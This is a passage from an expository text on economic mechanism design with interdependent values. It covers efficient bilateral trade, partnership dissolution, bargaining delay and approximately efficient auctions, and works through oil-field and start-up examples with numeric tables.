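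The governments also had to choose how much freedom to give the bidders. Germany sold blocks of spectrum and let the bidders assemble them into licences. Jehiel and Moldovanu based a simple model on that sale. Suppose there are four blocks and five bidders, each allowed to buy one or two blocks at a uniform price. A firm earns 10 with two blocks in a market of two firms, and 4 with one block in a market of three.

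An outsider will pay at most 4 for a block. Two firms will therefore buy two blocks each, with each firm paying 8 and keeping a profit of 2. Neither will give up its second block to save 4, because a third firm would then enter and its own profit before payment would fall from 10 to 4. The flexible rules let the bidders choose a market with only two competitors, and part of what they pay for is keeping out a third. If the government instead offered one large and two small licences, it would be sure of three competitors. Whether this is better for the country depends on how much consumers gain from the extra competition and how much they lose because some operators have less capacity.

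## Bilateral trade and the division of partnerships

The 2001 impossibility theorem allows the designer to lose any amount of money and to force everyone to take part. In ordinary bargaining, however, a seller can keep its property and a buyer can walk away, so each must expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out (the participation constraint). There is usually no outsider to cover a shortfall, so the seller must receive exactly what the buyer pays (budget balance).

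Requiring voluntary participation and no outside money can rule out efficient trade even with private values. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each privately know their own value, and either value might be the higher one, no procedure that meets both requirements always leads to efficient trade. Each side can gain by misstating its value, and the gains from trade are too small to cover the payments needed to make both sides report honestly.

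With interdependent values, the shortfall may be larger or smaller, depending on whether good news for one side is good or bad news for the other. This is true even in the simplest case, where each signal is a single number and the single-crossing condition holds.

### What efficient trade costs

Suppose a company owns an oil field and its neighbour wants to buy it. The seller's signal s comes from its own wells, and the buyer's signal b comes from the wells next door. The signals are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, in millions of dollars. The field is worth

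s + g·b to the seller
b + g·s to the buyer

where g is a number below 1 that measures how much each side's information matters to the other. The buyer's value exceeds the seller's by (1 − g)(b − s), so trade is efficient whenever b is greater than s. The expected value of b − s, counted as zero when it is negative, is 1/6, so efficient trade creates (1 − g)/6 on average.

The generalized Vickrey payments give both sides an incentive to report their signals truthfully. The buyer pays its value at the lowest signal with which it would still have bought, which is s, so it pays (1 + g)s. The seller receives its value at the highest signal with which it would still have sold, which is b, so it receives (1 + g)b. If g is ½, s is 0.4 and b is 0.8, the field is worth 0.8 to the seller and 1.0 to the buyer. The buyer pays 0.6 and the seller receives 1.2, so an outsider has to supply the remaining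 0.6.

In general, each side gains b − s from the trade regardless of g, so together they gain 2(b − s). The trade creates only (1 − g)(b − s), so the shortfall is (1 + g)(b − s) whenever they trade, or (1 + g)/6 on average.

No other payments are cheaper. A buyer with signal b trades with probability b, so by the slope argument in the proof of the 2001 theorem, its expected payoff must rise with its signal at the rate b. A buyer with signal 0 must get at least 0, so a buyer with signal b must get at least b²/2, which averages 1/6. A seller with signal s keeps the field with probability s, so its payoff from taking part rises at the rate s, while its payoff from staying out rises at the rate 1. Its gain from taking part must then be at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The two sides must together gain at least 1/3 on average, but trade creates only (1 − g)/6, so the shortfall is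 at least (1 + g)/6.

The subsidy equals the gains from trade when values are private (g = 0) and exceeds them when g is positive. In *Partnerships, lemons and efficient trade*, Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu (1999) find the same pattern in a general model, where efficient trade is harder than with private values if each valuation increases with the other side's signal, and easier if each decreases with it.

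Negative interdependence can remove the problem altogether. Suppose g is −1 and each side's value for the field rises by 2 million. The increase changes neither the gains from trade nor the subsidy. The field is then worth 2 + s − b to the seller and 2 + b − s to the buyer. A fixed price of 2 million gives each side a gain of b − s whenever trade is efficient, so both will report honestly and no outsider has to pay.

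### Trading less often

Without a subsidy, the two sides can still trade when the gains are large. Suppose they trade only if b exceeds s by at least some amount δ. The buyer then pays its value at a signal of s + δ, the seller receives its value at a signal of b − δ, and each gains b − s − δ. When they do trade, b − s averages (1 + 2δ)/3. For the payments to balance on average, the gains from trade must equal what the two sides keep:

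(1 − g)(1 + 2δ)/3 = 2(1 − δ)/3

which gives δ = (1 + g)/(2(2 − g)). This is the best rule available, because the trades it gives up are the least valuable ones. Payments that balance on average can also be rearranged to balance in every case, as long as the signals are independent.

| g | Average gains from efficient trade | Subsidy needed for efficiency | Smallest b − s at which they trade without a subsidy | Share of the gains achieved without a subsidy |
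|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $250,000 | $83,000 | 0.10 | 97% |
| 0 | $167,000 | $167,000 | 0.25 | 84% |
| 0.5 | $83,000 | $250,000 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.9 | $17,000 | $317,000 | 0.86 | 5% |

When g is 0.9, trade has almost stopped, but it would create little value anyway. The dollar loss is largest at intermediate values of g, where the potential gains are still substantial and the two sides miss many of them.

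### When everyone knows that trade is efficient

The best-known example of interdependence stopping trade comes from Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose a car of quality w is worth w to its owner and 1.5w to a buyer, and only the owner knows w, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At any price p up to 1, only owners of cars worth less than p will sell. Those cars have an average quality of p/2, so they are worth 0.75p on average to the buyer, who therefore refuses every price. In experiments on the purchase of a company, however, buyers often make an offer anyway. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe Akerlof's paper as showing that competitive markets can be inefficient when people care about information that others hold.

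The buyer and the seller both know that trade is efficient, yet they cannot agree on a price. This cannot happen with private values, because if the buyer's lowest possible value exceeds the seller's highest, both will accept any price in between.

In the oil-field example, suppose g is ½ and the field is worth an extra 0.8 to the buyer, perhaps because it already owns a pipeline there. The buyer's value now always exceeds the seller's by at least 0.3, so efficiency always requires trade. Since the two sides' reports cannot affect whether they trade, each must face the same average price whatever it reports. A buyer with a signal of 0 expects the field to be worth 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 and will pay no more than that. A seller with a signal of 1 expects it to be worth 1.25 and will accept no less, so an outsider would have to add 0.2 million to every sale to cover the difference.

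According to Kunimoto and Zhang's *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (2020), Fieseler and colleagues proved that if signals are independent and single crossing holds, efficient and voluntary trade with a balanced budget requires a fixed price at which every buyer type and every seller type would trade. Gresik had derived a different condition in 1991 and had also studied the best allocation when efficiency is unattainable. Samuelson had studied the best allocation in 1984 for the case in which only one party is informed.

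Whether efficient trade is possible also depends on when each side learns its signal. Liu, Lu and Shi (2026), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade under Sequential Revelation*, let the buyer learn its signal first, so that the seller can commit before learning its own. This restores efficiency with private values but can fail to do so with interdependent ones. In the oil-field example, a seller that commits before learning its signal needs to gain only on average, so it no longer has to receive 1/6. The buyer still needs 1/6, and trade creates (1 − g)/6, which is exactly enough if g is 0 and falls short by g/6 if g is positive. In the paper's general model, too, feasibility depends on how the seller's cost responds to the buyer's signal.

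Kojima and Yamashita (2017), in *Double auction with interdependent values*, designed an auction that never runs a deficit and approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

### Dissolving a partnership

In bilateral trade, the seller owns the object at the start, so each side knows its role. When two partners own the object jointly and one should take it over, neither knows in advance whether it will buy or sell. A likely buyer wants to understate its value and a likely seller wants to overstate it, so a partner who might be either has less reason to lie. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) showed that, with private values, partners can dissolve their partnership efficiently without outside money if no partner owns too large a share.

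Suppose instead that the buyer and the seller each own half of the oil field, with the same values as before. The partner with the higher signal should get the whole field. A partner with signal x gets it with probability x, so its payoff from taking part rises at the rate x, while its payoff from keeping its half rises at the rate ½. The gain from taking part is therefore smallest at a signal of ½, and at a signal of x it is at least (x − ½)²/2, which averages 1/24. So the two partners together must gain at least 1/12 on average, compared with 1/3 for a buyer and a seller.

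Dissolving the partnership creates (1 − g)/6, the same as efficient trade. This covers the necessary 1/12 as long as g is no greater than ½. If one partner owns a share β and the other owns 1 − β, the same calculation gives a subsidy of

(1 + g)/6 − β(1 − β)

Suppose two partners have independent signals drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and each values the whole firm at their own signal plus g times the other's. With private values (g = 0), the partnership can be dissolved efficiently, with voluntary participation and no outside subsidy, if each partner owns at least 21%. If g is ¼, each must own at least 30%, and if g is ½, only equal shares work. Above ½, no division of the shares works. If g is −½, a partner may own as little as 9%.

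A g of ½ is a lot of interdependence, but the uniform distribution is a favourable case. *Partnerships, Lemons and Efficient Trade* (Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu, 1999) shows that efficient dissolution can be impossible even if the common component of the valuations is arbitrarily small. For example, if 90% of signals lie almost exactly at ½ and the other 10% are spread evenly between 0 and 1, equal partners cannot dissolve efficiently when g is above 0.034. A partner with an unusual signal is almost certain to face one with an ordinary signal, so it knows whether it will buy or sell, and joint ownership gives it little reason to report its signal honestly.

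Equal shares are still the best choice if both partners' signals have the same distribution. Loertscher and Wasser (2019), in *Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships*, show that this holds with interdependent values when full efficiency is impossible and the partners use the best feasible mechanism. They suggest this may explain why fifty-fifty partnerships are so common.

The best mechanism for two equal partners can be simple. Each announces whether it wants to buy, sell or hold. If both want to buy or both want to sell, an auction decides which one does. If both want to hold, nothing happens. In all other cases they trade at a price fixed in advance for that combination of announcements. The option to hold protects partners with middling signals, who would otherwise be the least willing to take part.

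### One informed partner

The advantage of equal shares disappears if only one partner has private information. Jehiel and Pauzner (2004), in *Partnership Dissolution with Interdependent Values*, give the example of a start-up owned by an inventor and a venture-capital fund. The inventor has worked on the product and knows more about its prospects. Eventually one of them should take full control, the fund if the company mostly needs marketing, or the inventor if it needs more technical work.

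Suppose the company is worth w million dollars to the inventor, who knows w, and 2 + ½w million to the fund, which knows only that w is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. The fund should own the company if w is below 4, and the inventor should if w is above 4.

The inventor makes the right choice only if the whole company is valued at 4 million. At that price, the inventor sells its shares when w is below 4 and buys the fund's shares when w is above 4. But the fund loses either way, because the company is worth an average of 3 million to it when the inventor sells and 5.5 million when the inventor buys.

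If the inventor owns everything at the start, the fund overpays by $1 million 40% of the time, an average loss of $400,000. If the fund owns everything, it sells for $1.5 million too little 60% of the time, an average loss of $900,000. With mixed ownership, the loss is a weighted average of these two, or $650,000 with equal shares. An outsider would have to cover this loss to restore efficiency, and the payment is smallest when the inventor owns the whole company.

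Mixed ownership doesn't help here because, whatever the shares, the inventor least willing to take part is the one with a w of exactly 4, who neither gains nor loses by trading at the efficient price. When both partners are informed, changing the shares does change which signals make a partner least willing to take part, and this reduces the payments needed to get the partners to report their signals honestly.

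Without a subsidy, the fund must break even. The best mechanism then offers the inventor two prices. The inventor can sell its shares at a price that values the company at $2.67 million, or buy the fund's shares at a price that values it at $6 million. Otherwise, the original shares remain. If the inventor owned everything at the start, the company stays with the wrong owner when w is between 2.67 and 4, and the average loss is $44,000. If the fund owned everything, this happens when w is between 4 and 6, and the average loss is $100,000. With equal ownership, the average loss is $72,000.

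The two partners can therefore gain by trading early. The later loss is smallest if the fund sells its shares to the inventor before the inventor learns w. With private values, early trade can do harm. Klemperer and colleagues discussed a proposal by the U.S. Federal Communications Commission to hand out spectrum by lottery and let the winners resell it. Their result implies that a group of buyers with a share each would have reached a better allocation. In the start-up example, giving the whole company to one partner by a fair lottery is as good as keeping equal shares, because the loss from equal shares is the average of the losses from giving everything to one partner or the other.

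Jehiel and Pauzner's result requires each share to be worth roughly its proportion of the whole company. If half the shares are worth only 40% of the company's value, for instance because joint control slows every decision, ending the partnership creates extra value. The $650,000 loss then becomes a $200,000 surplus, and equal partners can dissolve the company efficiently without a subsidy. Jehiel and Pauzner also leave out the effect of initial shares on how hard each partner works.

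In *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, Moldovanu surveys the literature and draws a similar contrast. With private values, the main obstacle to efficient dissolution is that partners start with unequal shares, while with interdependent values, unequal information plays a major role.

These models all assume that the partnership should end. Fershtman, Szabadi and Wasser, in *Efficient resolution of partnership disputes*, study disputes in which it may be better for the partners to stay together. They find that efficient resolution is impossible unless the partnership is sufficiently ineffective.

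### Repeated offers and delay

A buyer and a seller who fail to agree today can try again tomorrow, and the gains from trade remain until they agree. If values are interdependent, though, repeated bargaining does not necessarily solve the problem, because the chance of a better offer tomorrow is a reason to refuse today's.

In a presentation of their work, Kunimoto and Zhang (2019) use an example from Roger Myerson's textbook. With probability 0.2 a good is worth 40 to the seller and 50 to the buyer, and with probability 0.8 it is worth 20 to the seller and 30 to the buyer. Only the seller knows which case holds. Trade always creates a gain of 10, but the good is worth only 34 to the buyer on average, and a seller who values it at 40 will not accept less than that.

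Suppose the buyer can make a new offer every day. It will eventually pay 40 only if it believes that the good is at least as likely to be high quality as low quality, so three-quarters of the low-quality sellers must already have sold at a lower price. But any seller who accepts a lower price reveals that its good is worth 30 to the buyer, so before offering 40 the buyer never offers more than 30. A low-quality seller can gain at most 10 by selling early, or 20 by waiting for 40. It will sell early only if the wait at least halves the value of a later sale. If the two sides discount the future at 10% a year, the wait must be about seven years.

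Making offers more often does not shorten the wait, because the delay separates low-quality sellers from the rest. If the buyer raised its price to 40 after a week, no low-quality seller would accept less in the meantime, and the buyer would lose money by paying 40.

The total gains are therefore at most 8 on average, with 6 from the low-quality sellers who trade at once and 2 from the remaining sellers, whose gains have halved. A buyer who could make a single final offer would offer 20, and the 80% of sellers with low-quality goods would accept, for an average gain of 8 as well.

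A designer who could commit in advance would do better. It could offer low-quality sellers 31.4 and buy from high-quality sellers at 40 with probability 57%. The buyer would lose a little on each low-quality good and recover the loss on the high-quality ones, and total gains would be 9.1. A buyer who bargains day by day would never pay 31.4 to a seller who has just revealed a low-quality good.

Deneckere and Liang analysed this kind of bargaining in *Bargaining with Interdependent Values* (2006), where an uninformed buyer makes all the offers and there is no deadline. If some one-round mechanism could achieve efficiency, the outcome approaches efficiency as the time between offers shrinks. If none could, frequent offers lead to short bursts in which agreement is likely, separated by long periods in which it is very unlikely. The outcome is then less efficient than under the best one-round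 mechanism, and can be less efficient than if the buyer could make only one offer.

### Trade with payments after the fact

Delayed payments can also make trade both voluntary and efficient. In Myerson's example, the two-stage Groves payments from the earlier sale of a used good achieve this if the designer lowers both the buyer's payment and the seller's receipt by 5. The seller then gets 45 for a good worth 40 to it, or 25 for a good worth 20, and the buyer gains 5 in both cases. Any reduction between 0 and 10 would work. Kunimoto and Zhang show that the mechanism always succeeds if only the seller has private information.

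Kunimoto and Zhang show that when both sides have private information in the oil-field example with a positive g, the two-stage Groves mechanism never makes both sides willing to take part. It would need a subsidy of (1 + 2g)/6, more than the (1 + g)/6 that the one-stage mechanism needs. When there is no trade, the two-stage mechanism pays the buyer an amount equal to the field's value to the seller. A buyer with good news about the field therefore profits from that news even without buying, so it costs more to get the buyer to report honestly.

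Kunimoto and Zhang's alternative, which they call the shoot-the-liar mechanism, makes no payments if there is no trade and nobody has lied. If trade is efficient according to the reports, the buyer gets the field and pays its full value, calculated from both reports. The buyer later reports its payoff. The seller receives the amount the buyer paid if the two agree, and otherwise pays a fine. If there is no trade, the seller later reports what the field was worth to it, and the buyer pays a fine if that amount contradicts the buyer's earlier report.

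Suppose g is ½, and a buyer with a signal of 0.8 reports 0.5. If the seller's signal is 0.4, they trade and the buyer pays 0.7 instead of 1.0. If the seller's signal is 0.6, they don't trade, and the seller discovers that the field is worth 1.0 to it. Based on the buyer's report, it should be worth 0.85, so the buyer pays the fine. In general, a buyer who reports r instead of b saves b − r with probability r and pays the fine with probability 1 − r. Since b is at most 1, a fine of 1 million always outweighs the saving.

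The seller can't gain by lying either, because the buyer's payoff would reveal the lie whenever they traded. When both are honest, nobody pays a fine and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. The seller is willing to take part because the buyer's value is higher than its own. The buyer gains nothing, so even a small cost of taking part would deter it.

This is possible because values are interdependent. With private values, the seller's payoff would contain no information about the buyer's signal. With a g of 0.01, the mechanism still works in theory, but a buyer who understated its signal by 0.1 would change the seller's payoff by only 0.001 million, or $1,000. The seller would have to measure the field's value to within that amount to detect the understatement.

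The fine also works only if the buyer might have to pay it. Suppose the buyer's signal has weight 0.2 in the seller's value, and the seller's signal has weight 0.6 in the buyer's. Trade is then efficient whenever b is greater than ½ s, so a buyer with a signal above ½ always gets the field. Such a buyer can report ½ and pay less. Because they still always trade, the seller never learns the field's value and nobody discovers the lie. In the 2019 version, Kunimoto and Zhang's condition for exact efficiency therefore requires that every buyer except the one with the highest signal face some chance of not trading. In the linear example, this holds if the seller's signal affects the buyer's value no more than the buyer's signal affects the seller's.

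As in Mezzetti's scheme for the drilling tract, changing the outcome at random on rare occasions would restore the chance of detecting a lie, with a small loss of efficiency. The published version, Kunimoto and Zhang (2026), *Efficient bilateral trade with interdependent values*, likewise presents an approximate shoot-the-liar mechanism, which achieves approximately efficient, voluntary trade under a condition on how each side's value depends on the other's information. The paper also characterizes when exact efficiency is possible.

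Galavotti, Muto and Oyama showed in 2011 that, under a condition they introduced, a two-stage mechanism can also dissolve a partnership efficiently and with voluntary participation, whatever the initial shares. In the linear example with a buyer and a seller, their condition holds only if the buyer's signal affects the seller's value as much as the seller's signal affects the buyer's.

Kunimoto and Zhang compare two-stage mechanisms to a tenure-track contract, in which a university upgrades a professor's position after seeing the quality of the work. They doubt that the approach suits art, because an owner cannot learn how much other people admire a painting by having it on the wall.

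## Approximately efficient auctions when the single-crossing condition fails

The 2001 theorem rules out full efficiency but leaves open how much value a designer must give up. The constrained-efficient mechanism determines this loss only for a designer who knows how the signals are distributed. Computer scientists usually want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the distribution, so that the auction achieves at least a fixed share of the best possible value whatever the signals are.

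An auction's approximation ratio is the best possible total value divided by the total value the auction achieves, in the worst case. If the auction uses lotteries, its value is the average over the lotteries. An efficient auction has a ratio of 1, and an auction with a ratio of 4 always achieves at least a quarter of the best value. Except for the bilateral trades at the end, every auction in this section is ex post incentive compatible, and no honest bidder loses money by taking part.

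### Why some condition is necessary

Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2016) proved that, when each signal is a single number, an allocation rule has payments that make honest reporting ex post optimal if and only if raising a bidder's signal, with the others' signals fixed, never lowers that bidder's chance of winning. Without single crossing, the efficient rule can violate this condition, because a higher signal for one bidder can raise another bidder's value by more and so move the object to that other bidder.

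Suppose only firm 1 knows whether a tract holds oil. Without oil, the tract is worth 1 to firm 1 and nothing to firm 2. With oil, it is worth 2 to firm 1 and 100 to firm 2. If there is no oil, an auction without lotteries achieves a value of 0 unless it gives firm 1 the tract. But if firm 1 wins when there is no oil, it must also win when there is oil, so the auction then achieves 2 instead of 100. Since the 100 could be arbitrarily large, no auction without lotteries can guarantee any positive share of the maximum value.

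Drawing lots among n bidders guarantees 1/n of the best value. Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2018) proved in *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* that no auction can guarantee more without a condition on the valuations. In their example, each of n firms has a signal of 0 or 1, and the object is worth 1 to a firm if all the other firms' signals are 1, and nothing otherwise. If every signal is 1, the firms' chances of winning add up to at most 1, so some firm wins with a probability of at most 1/n. If that firm's signal falls to 0, the object is still worth 1 to it but becomes worthless to everyone else. The firm's chance of winning cannot rise when its signal falls, so the auction achieves at most 1/n of the best value. The result holds even if the designer knows the distribution of the signals.

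### Coming close to single crossing

Eden and colleagues then relaxed the single-crossing condition instead of dropping it. Valuations are c-single-crossing if, for every pair of bidders i and j,

c × ∂v_i/∂s_i ≥ ∂v_j/∂s_i

c is the largest possible ratio of a bidder's signal's effect on a rival's value to its effect on the bidder's own value. Ordinary single crossing is the case c = 1. For the two drillers whose values are 2s − 1 and 3s − 2, c is 1.5. In the oil example above, firm 1's signal raises its own value by 1 and firm 2's by 100, so c is 100.

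With two bidders, an auction without lotteries can achieve a ratio of c. The designer starts from the lowest signals and gives the object to the bidder with the higher value. That bidder keeps it as its own signal rises, so the allocation is monotone. The rival's value can overtake the winner's, but it never exceeds c times the winner's value. The designer then raises the loser's signal by one step and repeats this. In the drilling example, driller 1 gets the tract whenever it is worth drilling. If s is 2, the tract yields 3 instead of 4. The loss is always less than a third.

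No auction without lotteries can guarantee an approximation ratio below c. Suppose each of two firms has a low or a high signal. If only firm 1's is high, the object is worth 1 to firm 1 and c to firm 2. If only firm 2's is high, the values are reversed. If both are high, it is worth c + 1 to each. To achieve a ratio below c, the auction must give the object to the firm with the low signal in the first two cases. By monotonicity, each firm would then also have to win when both signals are high, which is impossible.

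With n bidders, Eden and colleagues found an auction without lotteries whose ratio is (n − 1)c. Putting the bidders in random order lowers the ratio to 2c^(3/2)√n, and to 2c if the valuations also satisfy the condition described in the next subsection. With ten bidders and c = 1.5, these ratios are 13.5, 11.6 and 3. Choosing the winner at random has a ratio of 10, so only the ratio of 3 is an improvement.

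### Submodularity over signals

In the example where no auction is approximately efficient, the object is worth something to a firm only if all the other signals are high. In many markets, signals are more like substitutes. For example, a fifth survey of an oil field usually adds less than the first.

Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, made this the defining condition. A valuation satisfies submodularity over signals (SOS) if a signal raises it by less when the other signals are higher. For any bidders i and j, any increase δ, and any two sets of other signals with s_−j no higher than s′_−j,

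v_i(s_j + δ, s_−j) − v_i(s_j, s_−j) ≥ v_i(s_j + δ, s′_−j) − v_i(s_j, s′_−j)

Weighted sums of signals satisfy SOS with equality, as does any sum in which each signal enters through its own increasing function. SOS does not restrict whose value a signal affects most, so single crossing can fail completely. The example with one informed firm satisfies SOS because there are no other signals for the effect of that firm's signal to depend on. So even under SOS, auctions without lotteries cannot guarantee any fixed positive fraction of the efficient surplus.

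### The random-sampling auction

Suppose three firms compete for a tract, with all figures in millions of dollars:

v_1 = s_1 + 2s_2 + 2s_3
v_2 = 5 + s_2
v_3 = 5 + s_3

Firm 1 would get the most value from any oil, but it depends on the other firms' information. If s_1 and s_2 are both 1, firm 3 should win when s_3 is between 1 and 2 and lose to firm 1 when s_3 is higher. As with driller 1, no payments can achieve this allocation.

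In the random-sampling auction of Eden and colleagues, every firm reports its signal, and the auctioneer tosses a coin to make each firm either a candidate or an adviser, which cannot win. The auctioneer then calculates each candidate's value from its own signal and the advisers' signals, setting the other candidates' signals to zero. The candidate with the highest calculated value wins and, as in the generalized Vickrey auction, pays what its true value would be at the lowest signal that would still have won.

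Let the signals be 1, 1 and 4. The tract is then worth 11 to firm 1, 6 to firm 2 and 9 to firm 3. The coin tosses have eight equally likely outcomes.

| Candidates | Calculated values | Winner | Winner's true value | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | Firm 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | Firm 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | Firm 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 9, 6 | Firm 1 | 11 | 10 |
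| 1 and 3 | 3, 9 | Firm 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 6, 9 | Firm 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 6, 9 | Firm 3 | 9 | 6 |

The average value is 8, or 73% of the best possible 11.

Candidates are honest because a candidate's report affects only its own calculated value. When firms 1 and 3 are both candidates, firm 3 does not make firm 1 a stronger rival by reporting good news. This holds for every result of the coin tosses, so the firms would be honest even if they knew the result beforehand. Advisers are indifferent between lying and being honest, like the agents who report their payoffs in Mezzetti's mechanism.

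### Where the quarter comes from

The firm with the highest value is a candidate half of the time. When it is, SOS implies that its calculated value averages at least half of its true value. Multiplying the two halves gives the guarantee of one quarter.

To see why, take firm 1 and split the other firms into any two groups, S and T. It is equally likely that the advisers are exactly the firms in S and that they are exactly the firms in T. Write v(S) for firm 1's value when the auctioneer counts only the signals of S and firm 1, and define v(T), v(S and T) and v(none) in the same way. Adding T's signals raises the value by at least as much when S's signals are zero as when they are not:

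v(T) − v(none) ≥ v(S and T) − v(S)

Since v(none) is not negative, v(S) + v(T) is at least v(S and T), firm 1's true value, so the average of v(S) and v(T) is at least half that value. In the example, firm 1's calculated value is 3 with only firm 2 as adviser and 9 with only firm 3. These add up to 12, which is more than 11.

The winner's calculated value is at least as high as firm 1's, and its true value is at least as high as its calculated value. So the auction achieves at least ½ × ½ × 11 = 2.75 on average. The actual average is 8, which is higher mainly because the bound includes no value from cases where firm 1 is an adviser, even though another firm usually wins in those cases.

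If the signals were complements, v(S) and v(T) could both be zero while the true value was large. Eden and colleagues also cover milder complementarity, where a signal can matter up to d times as much when the others are higher. The ratio is then 2(d + 1), and no auction can guarantee a ratio below a constant times √d.

The random-sampling auction's guarantee of a quarter of the optimal welfare is better than that of drawing lots only when there are more than four bidders. With three bidders, drawing lots guarantees a third and would average 8.7 in the example. With fifty, it guarantees only 2%, compared with 25% for the random-sampling auction.

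### Why half is the limit

The example with one informed firm also shows that no lottery can guarantee more than half of the maximum value. When there is no oil, only firm 1 values the tract, so an auction that achieves more than half must give it to firm 1 more than half of the time. Firm 1's chance of winning cannot be lower when there is oil, so firm 2 then wins less than half of the time, and the auction achieves less than 51 of the possible 100. As firm 2's value grows, this upper bound falls towards half of the maximum.

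*Better Approximation for Interdependent SOS Valuations* (Lu, Sun and Zhou, 2022) narrowed the gap between 4 and 2 by combining two auctions. Random sampling does better when the two highest values are close, because the auction then loses little if the best firm is an adviser. The contribution-based mechanism does better when one firm's value is far above the others'.

A firm's contribution is the amount by which the highest value would fall if the firm dropped out and its signal became zero. Each firm wins with probability half its contribution divided by the highest value. In the example, the highest value would fall from 11 to 9 without firm 1, to 9 without firm 2 and to 6 without firm 3, so the firms win with probabilities of 9%, 9% and 23%. Otherwise nobody gets the tract. A higher signal never reduces a firm's chance, and under SOS the probabilities never add up to more than 1.

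The contribution-based mechanism averages only 3.6 here, because the tract is worth almost as much to firm 3 as to firm 1. If the second-highest value were close to zero, the mechanism would guarantee almost half of the best value. Lu and colleagues run the contribution-based mechanism 21% of the time and random sampling the rest of the time. In their random sampling, each firm becomes an adviser 54% of the time instead of 50%. The combined auction has a ratio of 3.315, so it guarantees about 30% of the best value.

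If each signal has only two possible values, the gap between the bounds closes, because Amer and Talgam-Cohen obtained a ratio of 2 in *Auctions with Interdependence and SOS* (2021). According to Lu and colleagues, this result proves that such an auction exists, but constructing it may take exponential time. With two bidders, allocating the item by coin toss already achieves a ratio of 2. For the general case, the best known bounds are still 2 and 3.315, according to Loiseau, Mauras and Xu's *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (2026).

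### Private valuation functions

So far, we have assumed that the auctioneer knows how each firm's value depends on the signals. In practice, a firm may keep its costs private, along with its test results. The auctioneer can then only ask the firm what the tract would be worth to it under different possible signals.

The problem is much harder when valuation functions are private, because a firm's chance of winning can then depend on its private information only through a single number, its actual value, apart from exceptions of measure zero. As a result, no auction can use single crossing to guarantee more than drawing lots does. The two drillers' oil estimates create the same obstacle.

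SOS still helps with this problem. The first auction for it, from 2022, had an approximation ratio that grew with the square of the logarithm of the number of bidders. Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2023) obtained a constant ratio of about 5.5 in *Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations*. Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2024) reduced it to 5 in *Private Interdependent Valuations*.

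The basic idea is easiest to see when values depend only on the highest signal. Suppose three firms have signals of 1, 2 and 5, and the tract is worth three times the highest signal to firm 1, the highest signal to firm 2, and twice the highest signal to firm 3. The values are then 15, 5 and 10. A firm qualifies if its value exceeds what the tract would be worth to each rival if the firm's own signal were zero. Firm 1 qualifies because its value exceeds its rivals' values of 5 and 10, which would be the same if its signal were zero. Firm 3 also qualifies, because if its signal were zero the tract would be worth only 6 to firm 1 and 2 to firm 2. Firm 2 does not qualify.

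The firm with the highest value always qualifies, and the only other firm that can qualify is the one whose signal supports that value. The auctioneer can therefore let each qualified firm win half the time, which gives an average value of 12.5 in the example. The firms have no reason to lie, because a firm's report about itself cannot change the numbers it has to beat. If up to d signals can each lower a firm's value, the same method has a ratio of d + 1, and no auction can do better.

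Under SOS, many signals may affect a firm's value, but if one removes each signal on its own, the resulting falls in value cannot add up to more than the value itself. In the three-firm example, removing s_1, s_2 and s_3 lowers firm 1's value by 1, 2 and 8, which add up to 11. At most two signals can therefore each account for at least half of a firm's value, so few firms can become serious rivals of the best one just because their own signals have been left out.

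### Several objects and several-dimensional signals

The random-sampling auction also has a ratio of 4 when the seller can serve several bidders at once, as long as every subset of a permitted group is also permitted. No auction without lotteries has a ratio below n − 1 for this general problem, even if single crossing holds.

Eden and colleagues' 2019 paper also covers multidimensional signals, as in the 2001 theorem. Each bidder may have a separate signal for every bundle of objects. The valuations must be separable, as the two drillers' were, and the part of a bidder's value that depends on the others' signals must satisfy SOS. The auctioneer again divides the bidders into candidates and advisers, then allocates the objects among the candidates to maximize the total calculated value.

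The payments adapt the Groves payment. Suppose a licence is worth 11 to a candidate, of which 6 comes from its own signal, 2 from an adviser's and 3 from another candidate's. Its calculated value is 8, which excludes the 3 from the other candidate's signal. If the licence would otherwise go to a candidate with a calculated value of 5, the winner pays 5 plus the excluded 3. It gains 3, the amount by which its presence raises the total calculated value, so honest reporting is best for the same reason as under the Groves payment.

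Separability makes this possible because the 3 does not depend on the winner's own report. Separability is also one of the exceptions to the 2006 theorem. Eden and colleagues leave open whether a constant ratio is possible without it, even when signals are one-dimensional. For one-dimensional signals with k possible values, they obtain a ratio of k + 3 under SOS. If increasing a signal also matters less when that signal is already high, the ratio becomes 2 log₂ k + 4.

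*Online Combinatorial Allocation with Interdependent Values* (2025) gives an algorithm with a ratio of 2e, or about 5.4, for bidders who arrive one at a time in random order. The algorithm allocates nothing to the first 37% of arrivals and uses their signals to value the objects for later bidders. The result requires valuations to be subadditive over signals (a condition related to SOS) and restricts how the objects combine.

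### Revenue and simpler formats

Most guarantees for the seller's revenue assume single crossing or something similar. In 2014, Chawla, Fu and Karlin showed how sellers who can serve several bidders at once can obtain approximately optimal revenue. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen found auctions that do this even when the seller doesn't know the distribution of the signals. Li showed that simple auctions based on VCG come close to the highest possible revenue if very high values are sufficiently rare.

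Eden and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller of one object can turn a welfare guarantee into a revenue guarantee if SOS holds. For c-single-crossing valuations, the approximation ratio for revenue grows with c². Combining the method with the random-sampling auction gives a constant share of the best possible revenue under SOS alone, with no crossing condition.

Bidders report their signals in all these auctions, but in a clock auction, such as the English auction, they only decide when to leave. Gkatzelis and co-authors showed in 2021 that clock auctions can also achieve approximately optimal welfare, under certain assumptions about the valuations and with finitely many signals.

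### Finding the best auction for a particular case

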